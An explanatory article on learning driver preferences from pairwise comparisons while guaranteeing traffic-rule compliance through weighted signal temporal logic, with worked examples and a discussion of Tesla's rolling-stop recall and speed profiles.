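# Learning driver preferences from pairwise comparisons under guaranteed traffic rules

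## Why not let a self-driving car simply learn what its user likes?

A self-driving car can nearly always carry out a manoeuvre in more than one acceptable way. It can brake early or late for a junction, or leave a long or short gap to the car ahead, and people differ in which they like. Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers such tastes from the choices a person makes. Researchers use it to fit a car's behaviour to its user, who would otherwise have to specify a comfortable gap or a pleasant rate of braking in numbers.

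Some driver preferences are illegal, though. At a stop sign, many drivers slow to a crawl, look around and roll on. This "rolling stop" is common and largely against the law, even in California, according to Fox Business' *Tesla recalling 54,000 Full Self-Driving vehicles that may run stop signs*. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024) motivate their work with the rolling stop, as a case where the car should stop completely even if the driver prefers not to. An algorithm that learns only from the driver's choices will learn to roll through stop signs, so the car will break the law even though the algorithm has worked as designed.

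Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues argue in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* that users will be less likely to switch off a system that suits them, so personalisation could itself prevent accidents that human error would cause. This is a prediction about behaviour, not a finding, but it explains why researchers want cars that both follow traffic rules and suit their users, instead of the same lawful car for everyone.

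### Asking instead of copying

The most direct way to learn a driving style is to record the user driving and imitate the recording, which researchers call a demonstration. The alternative is a pairwise comparison, in which the user chooses which of two trajectories they prefer. A trajectory is the record over time of a vehicle's position, speed and other measured quantities, and the user sees it as a video or feels it as a simulated ride. The resulting data are a list of pairs, with the preferred trajectory marked in each.

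Copying a user's driving assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with fifteen students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile track. In a second session, they rode as passengers through parts of the same route in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own, without being told that their own was included. In pilot runs, some people had recognised their driving from quirks of the simulator, which had over-sensitive steering and insensitive brakes, so the researchers adjusted both controls and smoothed the recorded path. They also changed the scenery and the order of the tasks. The participants rated every ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. To compare the styles on one scale,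 the researchers averaged normalised measurements, such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns, into a defensiveness score.

Nine of the fifteen participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks, and overall the preferred style was significantly more defensive than the participant's own (p = 0.012). Yet depending on the task, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they believed was their own, while 46 to 67 per cent failed to identify their actual style. The defensiveness of the style they believed was their own correlated strongly with that of the style they preferred (0.86) and much less with that of their actual driving (0.40).

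The result deserves some caution. The significance test counts each participant once per task, and again for ties, so about sixty data points come from fifteen people and the p-value is probably lower than it should be. When each task was considered separately, the difference was significant on only two of the four, and on one task participants chose, on average, a more aggressive style than their own. The simulator also gave no sensation of motion, and participants picked the best of four styles, which may not have been the style they wanted.

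Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes a later study by Nojoumian and Craig that found an exception. People who trust or somewhat trust self-driving cars wanted a car that matched their own driving, and their aggressiveness scores as drivers did not differ significantly from the scores of the car they wanted. The lack of a significant difference in one group doesn't prove a match, but it counts against concluding from Basu and colleagues that everyone wants a car that drives more calmly than they do.

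This disagreement matters less than it seems for the choice of method. If some users want their own style and others want a gentler one, recordings of their driving cannot distinguish the two groups, but asking them can. Basu and colleagues also found that the gap between a person's own style and the preferred one changed with the task, so copying the user's driving with a fixed correction, such as making it ten per cent calmer, would not work either. Their study is evidence against copying, but it does not directly support comparisons, because the participants gave ratings.

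Pairwise comparisons are convenient because the user needs no numerical scale and, as Karagulle and colleagues point out, pairs divide the problem into small batches. They also let the researcher control what the user sees. In their own studies, Karagulle and colleagues built every question from trajectories that satisfy a formal statement of the traffic rules, whereas a recording of someone who rolls through stop signs already contains the violation. However, a comparison provides less information than a demonstration, because each answer shows only which of two trajectories the user prefers, while a demonstration supplies a whole trajectory.

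### From choices to a score

A list of answers covers only the pairs that the user saw. To rank new trajectories, a learner needs a score for each one, and the usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $u(A)$ for the user's score of trajectory $A$. The model sets the probability that the user picks $A$ over $B$ at

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)}+e^{u(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(A)-u(B))}}$$

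The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, which Karagulle and colleagues interpret as the user being unable to decide. A probability close to 0 or 1 indicates a strong opinion.

The learner uses the formula to find the scores that make the user's actual answers most probable. Suppose a user compares a rolling stop $R$ with a full stop $F$ ten times and picks $R$ eight times. With equal scores, every answer has probability 0.5. Raising $u(R)$ makes the eight answers for $R$ more probable and the two for $F$ less probable, and at first the gain outweighs the loss. If $p$ is the probability of picking $R$, the logarithm of the probability of all ten answers is $8\ln p + 2\ln(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.8$. The learner therefore scores the rolling stop higher than the full stop by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, the difference that gives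 $p = 0.8$. It treats the two contrary answers as wavering instead of failing on a contradiction.

In practice, a learner computes a trajectory's score as a weighted sum of measured features, so it can also score trajectories the user never saw. It adjusts the weights to make the user's answers as probable as possible. The Bradley-Terry learner that Karagulle and colleagues built for comparison with their own method uses six features. Five describe fluctuations in the recorded quantities, from slow to rapid, and the sixth measures how well the trajectory keeps the traffic rule.

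The sixth feature cannot guarantee that the car follows traffic rules, because it is only one term in a sum. If the user likes a trajectory enough on the other five features, they can make up for a broken rule. The score also has no meaningful zero. Adding 100 to every score leaves all the predicted choices the same, so no score can serve as a cutoff below which a trajectory counts as illegal.

Restricting the questions to lawful driving does not solve this problem. Suppose a user compares only full stops and always picks the shortest. Every option is lawful, but a score that rises as the stop gets shorter will be higher still if the car does not stop at all. In a small test on one participant's answers, a Bradley-Terry learner trained only on lawful pairs scored the rule-violating trajectory higher more often than not.

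### Rolling stops and speed profiles on the road

Carmakers have already met the conflict in a cruder form. In October 2020, Tesla gave early testers of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a function called "rolling stop". Tesla described it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Once the user enabled the function in the profile settings, the car would travel through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla recalled the 53,822 cars concerned and disabled the function by a software update. It knew of no collisions or injuries.

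Tesla's conditions guarded against hitting anyone, but they left out the rule that a car must stop at a stop sign whether or not anybody is there. Avoiding collisions and obeying traffic law are separate constraints, and a system can do much to prevent collisions without obeying the law. A year later, a much larger recall covered 362,758 cars, and Fortune (2023) reported that the regulator's concerns again included incomplete stops, along with failures to follow speed limits.

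Today's version, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), offers a menu of tastes. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, lists five speed profiles:

| Profile | Tesla's description, in short |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | keeps to slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
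| Hurry | drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | drives faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

Only the first description promises a speed below the limit. In Larry's World's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, a journalist who tried the profiles found that Chill ran a couple of miles per hour over the limit and Standard went fast enough to earn a ticket. This is one person's test, but it fits Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, which give more assertive profiles higher maximum speeds. Electrek reported that cars were seen rolling through stop signs within a day of Mad Max's release in October 2025. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that the regulator asked Tesla for information about the mode and stressed that the human behind the wheel remains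 fully responsible for obeying traffic law. Earlier that month, the regulator had opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Teslas and 58 reports of traffic violations under FSD.

Tesla drivers in Europe can set a margin by which the car may exceed the speed limit. On 3 November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved a cut in the maximum margin from 50 to 10 per cent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The setting will also return to zero at each start, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*. The RDW justifies the margin on grounds of safety and traffic flow. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, had objected to the function itself in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). EU member states may vote on approving the system on 15 December, according to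 ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

None of these products learns from comparisons. The user picks a setting, and a supervising driver is responsible for the result. But the products show that some users want driving that breaks the rules and that a manufacturer will supply it. The European dispute also raises the question of whether ten per cent over the limit is a violation or a tolerated margin, which no learning method can settle. Somebody has to decide this before a guarantee of lawful driving has a definite meaning.

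### Three requirements

Karagulle and colleagues set three requirements for a preference learner for driving. It must be expressive enough to capture different users' tastes. It must be safe, which they define in a later paper to mean that the model should never prefer a trajectory that breaks the rules to one that follows them. And its output must be usable in control design, so that a controller can use the learned model to generate driving, not just to rank existing clips.

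Each of the first two requirements is easy to meet alone. A model that checks only whether a trajectory is lawful meets the second but ignores the user's taste, while a Bradley-Terry learner with free weights can fit that taste but may rank an unlawful trajectory above a lawful one. The safety requirement applies only when one trajectory keeps the rules and the other breaks them, so the model can still rank two lawful trajectories however the user likes. But it has to hold for every such pair, including kinds of violation that never appeared in the training data. Adding examples of bad driving to the questions may make wrong rankings rarer, but it cannot rule them out. Karagulle and colleagues therefore write the rules in a temporal logic and build them into the score itself, letting the user's answers set only the weights of the rules' parts.

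## How can traffic rules carry a user's preferences without changing what is lawful?

Most traffic rules leave room for preference. A car that must stay at least two metres from a pedestrian can lawfully stay two metres away or ten. A precise rule therefore lets us determine both whether a trajectory satisfies it and by how wide a margin. Karagulle and colleagues let the user's preferences affect only the margins. This requires a formal language in which a computer can calculate a margin for any rule, and a proof that no set of preferences can change whether a trajectory satisfies the rules.

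### Writing a rule as a formula

Temporal logics are formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time, and engineers use them to monitor and control machines. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measured quantities such as speed and distance. Its simplest statements are predicates, which are inequalities that are true or false at a given moment. For example, "the gap is at least 2 metres" is written as the predicate $d-2\ge 0$, where $d$ is the gap in metres.

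STL gives each formula a number as well as a verdict. This number, the robustness, is positive when a trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates the formula, and its size is the margin. For the predicate $d-2\ge 0$, the robustness is simply $d-2$, so a gap of 5 metres scores 3 and a gap of 1.5 metres scores −0.5. Operators then build longer formulas out of predicates, and each operator has its own way of combining the numbers:

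| Formula | Holds when | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| $f\ge 0$ | the quantity $f$ is zero or more | $f$ |
| $\neg\phi$ ("not") | $\phi$ fails | the robustness of $\phi$ with its sign reversed |
| $\phi_1\wedge\phi_2$ ("and") | both parts hold | the smaller of the two values |
| $\phi_1\vee\phi_2$ ("or") | at least one part holds | the larger of the two values |
| $\Box\phi$ ("always") | $\phi$ holds at every moment | the smallest value over all moments |
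| $\Diamond\phi$ ("eventually") | $\phi$ holds at some moment | the largest value over all moments |

An "and" takes the minimum of its parts' values because every part must hold, while an "or" takes the maximum because one part is enough. "Always" is an "and" over all the moments of a recording, and "eventually" is an "or" over the same moments. A subscript can restrict either to a time window.

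The remaining operator, "until", joins both ideas. The formula $\phi_1\,\mathcal{U}\,\phi_2$ requires $\phi_2$ to become true at some moment and $\phi_1$ to hold until then. Its robustness is

$$\rho(\phi_1\,\mathcal{U}\,\phi_2)=\max_{t'}\ \min\Big(\rho(\phi_2,t'),\ \min_{t''\le t'}\rho(\phi_1,t'')\Big)$$

Here $t'$ is a moment at which $\phi_2$ might take over. For each $t'$, the computer takes the smaller of the lowest value of $\phi_1$ so far and the value of $\phi_2$ at $t'$. It then picks the largest result over all $t'$.

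### The pedestrian crossing, piece by piece

In their 2024 letter, Karagulle and colleagues write the rule for a car approaching a crosswalk as

$$\Box\big[(p\wedge x-x_{cross}\le 0)\Rightarrow (x-x_{cross}\le 0\ \,\mathcal{U}\ \neg p)\wedge (v\le v_{lim})\big]$$

The symbol $p$ means "a pedestrian is present". It has no natural margin, so its robustness is plus infinity when a pedestrian is present and minus infinity otherwise. The car's position is $x$ and the crosswalk's is $x_{cross}$, so $x-x_{cross}\le 0$ means that the car has not yet passed the crosswalk. The arrow means "if ... then", which in logic is short for "either the condition fails or the consequence holds". The part after the arrow requires the car to stay before the crosswalk until the pedestrian has gone and to keep its speed $v$ within the limit $v_{lim}$. The box at the front means that the whole rule applies at every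 moment.

The whole formula means that at every moment, if a pedestrian is present and the crosswalk is still ahead, the car must hold back until she has gone and must keep to the speed limit. The car can either stop or just slow down enough to let her cross, so many styles of approach satisfy the formula.

The formula also shows how much a rule's meaning depends on its translation into logic. By the usual convention, "and" binds more tightly than "if ... then", so the speed limit is part of the consequence, and a car that speeds after the pedestrian has gone satisfies the formula. "Until" also requires the pedestrian to leave at some point. If a recording ends while she is still crossing, it violates the formula even though the car waited correctly. Someone must also choose the value of $v_{lim}$, which the formula applies equally strictly whether it is the posted limit or, as in the European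 dispute over Tesla's speed margin, ten per cent more.

A short approach shows how the robustness works out. Suppose that the limit is 8 metres per second and that the recording has four moments, one second apart:

| Moment | Pedestrian | Distance to crosswalk (m) | Speed (m/s) | Smallest distance until she has gone (m) | Speed margin (m/s) | Robustness at this moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
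| 0 | present | 12 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | present | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | present | 5 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | gone | 5 | 0 | – | – | plus infinity |

While the pedestrian is present, the value at each moment is the smaller of the two margins. Once she has gone, the condition before the arrow is false, so the rule's value is infinite and that moment doesn't affect the minimum. "Always" takes the lowest of the four values, which is the speed margin at the start, so the whole trajectory scores 2.

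Robustness is sound, meaning that a positive value implies the trajectory satisfies the rule and a negative value implies it violates the rule. Zero implies neither. For example, a gap of exactly 2 metres has robustness 0 for both "the gap is at least 2 metres", which it satisfies, and "the gap is not at least 2 metres", which it violates. Stop signs make such borderline cases a serious obstacle.

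### Giving the parts and the moments weights

Plain robustness ranks lawful trajectories, but it ranks them the same way for every user. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, illustrate this problem with a task that a system must complete within five time steps. One signal is 1 only at the second step, another is 1 only at the last, and both are 0 otherwise. The robustness of "eventually" is the signal's largest value, so both signals score 1, although a user may well want the task done early.

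Their remedy, weighted STL (WSTL), attaches a positive number to each part of an "and" or "or", and to each moment in an "always" or "eventually". The weights leave the verdict of the formula as it was and change only its robustness. Mehdipour and colleagues leave open how exactly the weights should enter the calculation and study several possibilities. Karagulle and colleagues choose the simplest, which is to multiply:

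$$r(\phi_1\wedge\phi_2)=\min\big(w_1\,r(\phi_1),\ w_2\,r(\phi_2)\big),\qquad r(\Box\phi)=\min_t\ w_t\,r(\phi,t)$$

Here $r$ is the weighted robustness. "Or" and "eventually" work the same way but with a maximum. "Until" has a set of weights for each of its two parts, while predicates and "not" have no weights. If all the weights equal 1, $r$ equals the plain robustness. In the five-step task, weights of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the six moments would give the early signal a score of 5 and the late one a score of 1.

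Even a simple formula has many weights. On a recording with a hundred moments, "Always keep the gap and the speed limit" has one weight for each moment and one for each of its two parts. A weight valuation assigns a number to every unknown weight, and the learner looks for a valuation under which the trajectories the user picked score higher than those they rejected.

Mehdipour and colleagues assumed that someone would specify the weights. Karagulle and colleagues doubt that a user could, because the weights are hard to interpret. They assume instead that each user has a weight valuation, possibly without knowing it, and that all users have the same rules in mind but attach different importance to the parts of those rules. However, people may also judge a ride by things that no traffic rule mentions, such as how smoothly the car brakes.

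### Three trajectories and one rule

A small example shows what the weights can and cannot change. The rule is "the gap is at least 2 metres and the speed is under the limit", and the three trajectories have the margins below. For simplicity, each margin is the lowest over the whole trajectory, and all moments have weight 1.

| Trajectory | Gap margin (m) | Speed margin (m/s) | Unweighted score | Score with weights 0.3 (gap) and 1 (speed) | Sum of the margins |
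|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 4 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 3.5 |
| C | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.15 | 4.5 |

Without weights, B scores higher because its smaller margin (1.5) is larger than A's (1). Weights of 0.3 and 1 change A's margins to 0.9 and 1 and B's to 0.45 and 2, so A now scores higher, by 0.9 to 0.45. The weighted scores therefore represent a user who prefers A instead of one who prefers B, and both preferences are lawful.

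C breaks the rule because its gap is half a metre too short. Its gap margin of −0.5 stays negative under any positive weight, so the minimum of its weighted margins is also negative, however far below the speed limit C drives. In a sum like the Bradley-Terry learner's, the low speed would offset the short gap, and adding up the margins puts C ahead of both lawful trajectories. A larger weight on the gap would correct this case, but another trajectory could still make up for a short gap by driving even more slowly.

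In this example, a single answer reveals little about the user's weights. If the weight on speed stays at 1, A wins when the weight on the gap is below two thirds, and B wins when it is above. A user who picks A over B tells the learner only that the gap's weight is below two thirds.

### Why no weighting can change the verdict

The argument for soundness needs little more than the fact that multiplying a number by a positive number does not change its sign. Karagulle and colleagues apply it at each step of the calculation, from the predicates up to the complete formula:

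1. Predicates have no weights, so their weighted and unweighted values are the same.
2. "Not" reverses the sign of the weighted value and of the unweighted value alike.
3. In an "and", a positive weight leaves the sign of each part as it was. The minimum is positive if all the parts are positive, negative if any part is negative, and otherwise zero. Its sign thus depends only on the signs of the parts, which the weights have not changed.
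4. In an "or", the maximum is positive if any part is positive, negative if all the parts are negative, and otherwise zero. Again, only the signs matter.
5. "Always", "eventually" and "until" are minima and maxima over moments, so the same reasoning covers them.

No step changes a sign, so the weighted robustness of the whole formula has the same sign as the unweighted robustness. Because the unweighted robustness is sound, the weighted robustness is too.

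Other rules besides multiplication also have this property. Mehdipour and colleagues prove that a weighted robustness is sound exactly when its way of combining values is "sign-consistent". For an "and" or an "always", the combined value must have the same sign as the smallest of the values that go into it, and for an "or" or an "eventually", the same sign as the largest. Researchers who design other weighted scores therefore need to check only this condition. Smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum, which make the score easier to optimise, do not always satisfy it.

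Soundness means that a trajectory that satisfies the rules never scores below zero, and one that violates them never scores above zero. An unlawful trajectory therefore can't outscore a lawful one, though the two can tie at zero. This holds for every positive weight valuation, even one that the learner has fitted badly or to contradictory answers. It also holds for kinds of violation the learner has never seen, as the safety requirement demands. If a user prefers a rolling stop to a full stop, no positive weights can reproduce that answer, so the learner will get the pair wrong.

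The weights must be strictly positive, however. Suppose the gap in the example has weight zero. C's gap margin becomes 0 × −0.5 = 0, and its score is the smaller of 0 and 5, which is 0. A and B also score 0, so the unlawful trajectory now ties with the lawful ones. A negative weight would be worse, because it would turn the violation into a positive margin.

The 2024 letter correctly defines the weights as positive, but the last sentence of its proof mistakenly extends the result to all "nonnegative" weights, which would include zero. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic with Applications* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) requires strictly positive weights throughout.

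### What a weight means

Under plain multiplication, a user who cares about one part of a rule often has a low weight on it, although one would expect a high one. The score is a minimum, and a small weight makes a positive number smaller, so the part with the smaller weight tends to decide the score. In the example, the weight of 0.3 made the gap decisive for both A and B, and A won because its gap was wider.

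In other places, a large weight does make a part more influential. "Or" and "eventually" pick the largest number, so a large weight helps a positive value to be picked. Karagulle and colleagues give the example of a car that must avoid the combination of two conditions, which they write as "not" in front of an "and". If the car avoids the combination and both conditions have the same margin, the one with the larger weight determines the result. They conclude that the size of a weight is hard to interpret, but the order in which the weights rank trajectories is easy to interpret. In their 2025 paper, they go further and call the learned result interpretable, in contrast to a neural network, because the weights represent the importance of parts and moments. The result is interpretable only to a reader who knows which operator each weight belongs to and whether its margin is positive or negative.

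Mehdipour and colleagues avoid the reversal with a more complex formula. They first divide each weight by the sum of the weights to get shares that add up to 1. A part with share $\bar{w}$ has its margin multiplied by $1-\bar{w}$ if the margin is positive and by $\bar{w}$ if it is negative. In one of their examples, two parts have weights of 4 and 2 and a margin of 0.25 each. The shares are two thirds and one third, so the first margin shrinks to about 0.08 and the second to about 0.17. The part with the larger weight therefore determines the minimum. Both factors are positive, so this version is also sound. A large weight also still matters when the car has to break one rule or another, the case Mehdipour and colleagues had in mind. Karagulle and colleagues gave up this advantage for a simpler calculation.

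The scores also depend on the choice of units, because the minimum in the example compares metres directly with metres per second. If we record speed in kilometres per hour, A's speed margin becomes 3.6 and B's becomes 7.2. The unweighted scores are then 3 for A and 1.5 for B, so the winner changes even though both cars drive as before. The unweighted score is therefore not a neutral baseline for a user's preferences, because the units already set an arbitrary relative weight between gap and speed. A learner can correct for this, since dividing the weight on speed by 3.6 restores the old scores exactly. But a statement such as "this user's weight on the gap is 0.3" is meaningless without the units.

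### Lawful tastes that the weights can't express

Weights can change which part of a rule determines a trajectory's score, but they can't express a preference for smaller margins. Suppose a fourth trajectory, D, keeps half a metre more than the required gap and drives half a metre per second below the limit. D is lawful, and a brisk driver might like it best. But A has a larger margin than D on both parts of the rule, and multiplying both trajectories' margins by the same positive weights preserves that order, so D scores below A under every weight valuation. With this formula, the learner cannot represent a user's lawful preference for staying close to the car ahead and close to the speed limit.

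The same is true of any rule made up of "at least" and "at most" conditions without a "not". If one trajectory has wider margins than another on every condition at every moment, it always scores higher. Mehdipour and colleagues list a version of this property, monotonicity, as desirable, and it is desirable when measuring how well a system meets its specification. But when the score is used to measure taste, monotonicity builds in the assumption that users like caution in everything the rule mentions. Weights on the moments reduce this effect a little. A car that brakes early has wide margins at first and perhaps narrower ones later, so often neither of two lawful approaches has wider margins at every moment, and the weights can then determine which scores higher.

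Another option is to add parts to the formula. In their driving-simulator study, Karagulle and colleagues use an overtaking rule whose legal requirement is to stay at least 2 metres from the car being overtaken. They add three conditions, which require the lateral distance, the longitudinal distance and the relative speed never to be negative. Any car that completes a safe overtaking manoeuvre already satisfies these conditions, so they forbid nothing more. They are included to add weights, so that the formula can represent more preferences. For example, the margin of the relative-speed condition grows as the car passes faster, so the formula can reward a quick manoeuvre.

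The trick would also let D win. If the speed limit is 14 metres per second, A drives at 13 and D at 13.5. We can add the trivial condition "the speed is at least zero", whose margin is the speed itself, and give it a weight of 0.01 while the other two parts keep a weight of 1. A then scores 0.13 and D scores 0.135, while C still scores below zero.

The added conditions are harmless only if they are trivial. Soundness applies to the complete formula, which includes both the traffic rules and the conditions added to express taste. If a designer added a strict comfort condition, a lawful emergency stop that broke it would score below zero, just like a trajectory that ran over the stop line. The designer must therefore choose conditions that every reasonable lawful manoeuvre satisfies. The range of tastes the learner can capture depends on this choice, which is made before the user answers any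 questions.

### The trouble with a full stop

The rolling stop motivates the whole approach, yet the rule against it is the one that fits the method worst. Karagulle and colleagues write the stop-sign rule as

$$\Diamond\Box(x-x_{stop}\ge 0\wedge v=0)\wedge\Box(v\ge 0)$$

"Eventually always" means that from some moment until the end of the recording, the car stands still before the sign. The last part forbids rolling backwards. A car that stops properly and then drives on violates the formula, so the recording has to end while the car is still waiting. The formula is also inconsistent with the pedestrian rule, where "before the crosswalk" meant that $x$ was smaller than the crosswalk's position, because here "before the sign" means that $x$ is larger than the sign's position. Either the two scenarios measure position in opposite directions or one of the inequalities is misprinted. If position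 is measured as in the pedestrian rule, the printed formula requires the car to stop at or beyond the sign.

The main difficulty is the condition $v=0$. STL has only inequalities, so it expresses the equation as two of them, $v\ge 0$ and $-v\ge 0$. Their margins are $v$ and $-v$, and the smaller of the two is never positive. A car rolling at 2 metres per second gets −2, and a car at rest gets 0, which is the best possible value. An "and" joins this condition to the rest of the rule and takes the smallest margin, so the whole rule can't score above zero. A car waiting three metres before the sign scores the smaller of 3 and 0, and a car waiting one metre before it scores the smaller of 1 and 0. All lawful stops therefore score exactly zero, and since zero times any weight is still zero, the weights can't rank one lawful stop above another.

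Karagulle and colleagues consider such formulas common in driving, and they get around the problem by replacing the equation with a true-or-false signal. They add a quantity $b$ to the recording, which is plus infinity when the speed is zero and minus infinity otherwise, and use $b$ in place of $v=0$. For a car at rest, the smaller of its position margin and plus infinity is its position margin, so the other parts of the rule can reflect the user's preferences again. For a moving car, the result is minus infinity, whatever positive weights are used. The replacement therefore doesn't change which behavior is lawful.

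This part of the rule then no longer carries any preference. Infinity times any weight is still infinity, so the part never decides between two lawful stops. It also can't separate minor violations from serious ones, because creeping over the line at walking pace and racing over it both give minus infinity. Counting any speed up to 0.1 metres per second as stopped, instead of using infinite values, would make very slow rolling legal. It would also give a lawful stop a speed margin of at most 0.1, which would again be the smallest number in almost every comparison unless its weight were very large.

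The letter describes the replacement only for $v=0$, but the condition in the same formula that the speed is never negative has the same defect. Its margin is the speed itself, and the lowest speed of a car that stops is zero. Even with the replacement, the formula taken literally would give every lawful stop a score of zero. The learned scores in the experiments did distinguish between lawful stops, so either the software also treats this condition differently, or the simulated speeds never quite reach zero.

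If the software turns this condition into a true-or-false signal too, the score of a lawful stop can depend only on how far before the sign the car stands and when it came to rest. Speed and braking on the way there affect the score only by changing when the car stops. If two cars come to rest at the same moment, the one further back from the sign always scores higher, so no weight valuation could express a user's lawful preference for pulling right up to the line.

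For their simulator study, Karagulle and colleagues wrote a different rule for a stop sign with a pedestrian on the crosswalk. The car must always stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian, and at some point it must stand still for one unit of time, after which it may drive on. They again treat the speed condition as true or false, so the score depends not on the stop but on the distance to the pedestrian and two comfort conditions that any reasonable drive satisfies. These are upper limits on acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. This version allows a complete stop-and-go manoeuvre, but the printed formula does not specify where the car must stop. A car that rolled past the sign at a safe distance from the pedestrian and paused further down the road would satisfy it, and the learner could rank that trajectory first.

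## How does learning from comparisons become an optimisation problem?

Once the traffic rules are in a formula, only the weights are unknown, and each answer from the user narrows them down. The data are pairs $(s_i^+, s_i^-)$, where $s_i^+$ is the trajectory the user picked in comparison $i$ and $s_i^-$ is the one they rejected. In their 2024 letter, Karagulle and colleagues begin with a feasibility problem, which asks whether any solution exists at all. The learner must find a weight valuation $w$ such that

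$$r(s_i^+,\phi_w)>r(s_i^-,\phi_w)\quad\text{for every pair } i$$

Here $\phi_w$ is the formula with the weights from $w$ filled in, and $r$ is the weighted robustness.

Take again the rule "the gap is at least 2 metres and the speed is under the limit", and fix the weight on speed at 1. Suppose a user answers three questions about six lawful trajectories:

| Answer | Margins of the picked trajectory (gap, speed) | Margins of the rejected one (gap, speed) | Gap weights that fit the answer |
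|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 1.5, 2 | below 2/3 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 4, 0.5 | above 1/2 |
| 3 | 5, 1 | 2.5, 3 | below 2/5 |

Any gap weight between 1/2 and 2/3 fits the first two answers. The third answer rules out all of these weights, so the feasibility problem no longer has a solution. A learner that had to fit every answer would return nothing, even though these weights fit two of the three.

### Counting the pairs

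Karagulle and colleagues therefore ask for the valuation that puts as many pairs as possible in the right order:

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[r(s_i^+,\phi_w)>r(s_i^-,\phi_w)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the inequality in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The sum can take only finitely many values, so a maximum always exists, even when no valuation fits every pair. If some valuation does fit every pair, the maximum equals the number of pairs, and any valuation that reaches it also solves the feasibility problem. In the example, the maximum is 2.

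Real answers often conflict. People change their minds about close calls, and in the stop-sign part of their study, Karagulle and colleagues asked the same questions twice to see how consistent each participant was. If a user picks A over B the first time and B over A the second, no weights can satisfy both answers. Similarly, if a user picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no scores can satisfy all three. Counting lets the learner give up one answer and keep the other two, but it doesn't determine which one to give up. It also ignores the size of the difference between scores, so a trajectory that scores 0.001 more than the other counts as much as one that scores 10 more.

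### When the user prefers to break the rule

Now suppose the user also picks trajectory C, which follows half a metre too closely, over the lawful trajectory A. Soundness keeps C's score below zero and A's above zero for all positive weights, so this pair always adds 0 to the count. This answer alone would make the feasibility problem unsolvable. In the counting problem, the best count only changes from 2 out of 3 to 2 out of 4, and the same gap weights still achieve it.

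The unlawful preference adds the same constant to the total under every valuation, so it has no influence on which weights are chosen. In a Bradley-Terry learner, by contrast, the same answer would shift the weights towards whatever C does well.

The reverse case, in which the user picks a lawful trajectory over an unlawful one, is just as uninformative, because the pair counts as correct under every valuation. Such pairs can make a learner look better than it is. For one participant, Karagulle and colleagues trained their method on 50 pairs of lawful trajectories and fitted 46 of them (92 per cent). When they added 50 pairs of a lawful and an unlawful trajectory, the share rose to 96 per cent, which is exactly what 50 automatically correct pairs would produce.

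### Consistent answers that still don't fit

No choice of weights fits all three answers in the table, because a rule with only two weights cannot express that combination of tastes. The answers do not contradict one another, since they concern six different trajectories. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, examine how common this problem is. Earlier work, including their own, had assumed that weighted formulas were flexible enough and tested this only by experiment.

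Their example has the rule "$x\ge 0$ and $y\ge 0$" and four single-moment trajectories, with $(x,y)$ equal to (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). Four trajectories can be ranked in 24 ways, but the weights can produce only a few of them. For instance, no weights fit a user who likes extremes and picks the first trajectory over the second and the fourth over the third. The first choice requires the weight on $y$ to be more than 16 times the weight on $x$, and the second requires it to be less than a sixteenth of the weight on $x$.

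The remedy is to write the rule twice, joined by "or". The doubled rule forbids exactly what the original forbids, but each copy has its own weights. With weights of 7.2 on $x$ and 0.25 on $y$ in one copy, and the reverse in the other, the two extreme trajectories score 0.9 and the two moderate ones 0.5. The doubled rule can produce all 24 orders. Joining the copies with "and" would add weights but no expressive power, because the minimum of two minima is just another minimum over $x$ and $y$.

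The placement of "always" also affects which preferences can be represented. In "always (gap and speed)", each margin is multiplied by a weight for the moment and a weight for the part, so the ratio between the gap's weight and the speed's weight must be the same at every moment. "Always gap, and always speed" permits the same driving but has separate moment weights for the two quantities, so it can represent a user who cares about the gap early in a manoeuvre and about speed later. A designer who treats the two versions as interchangeable because they are legally equivalent may unknowingly exclude some preferences.

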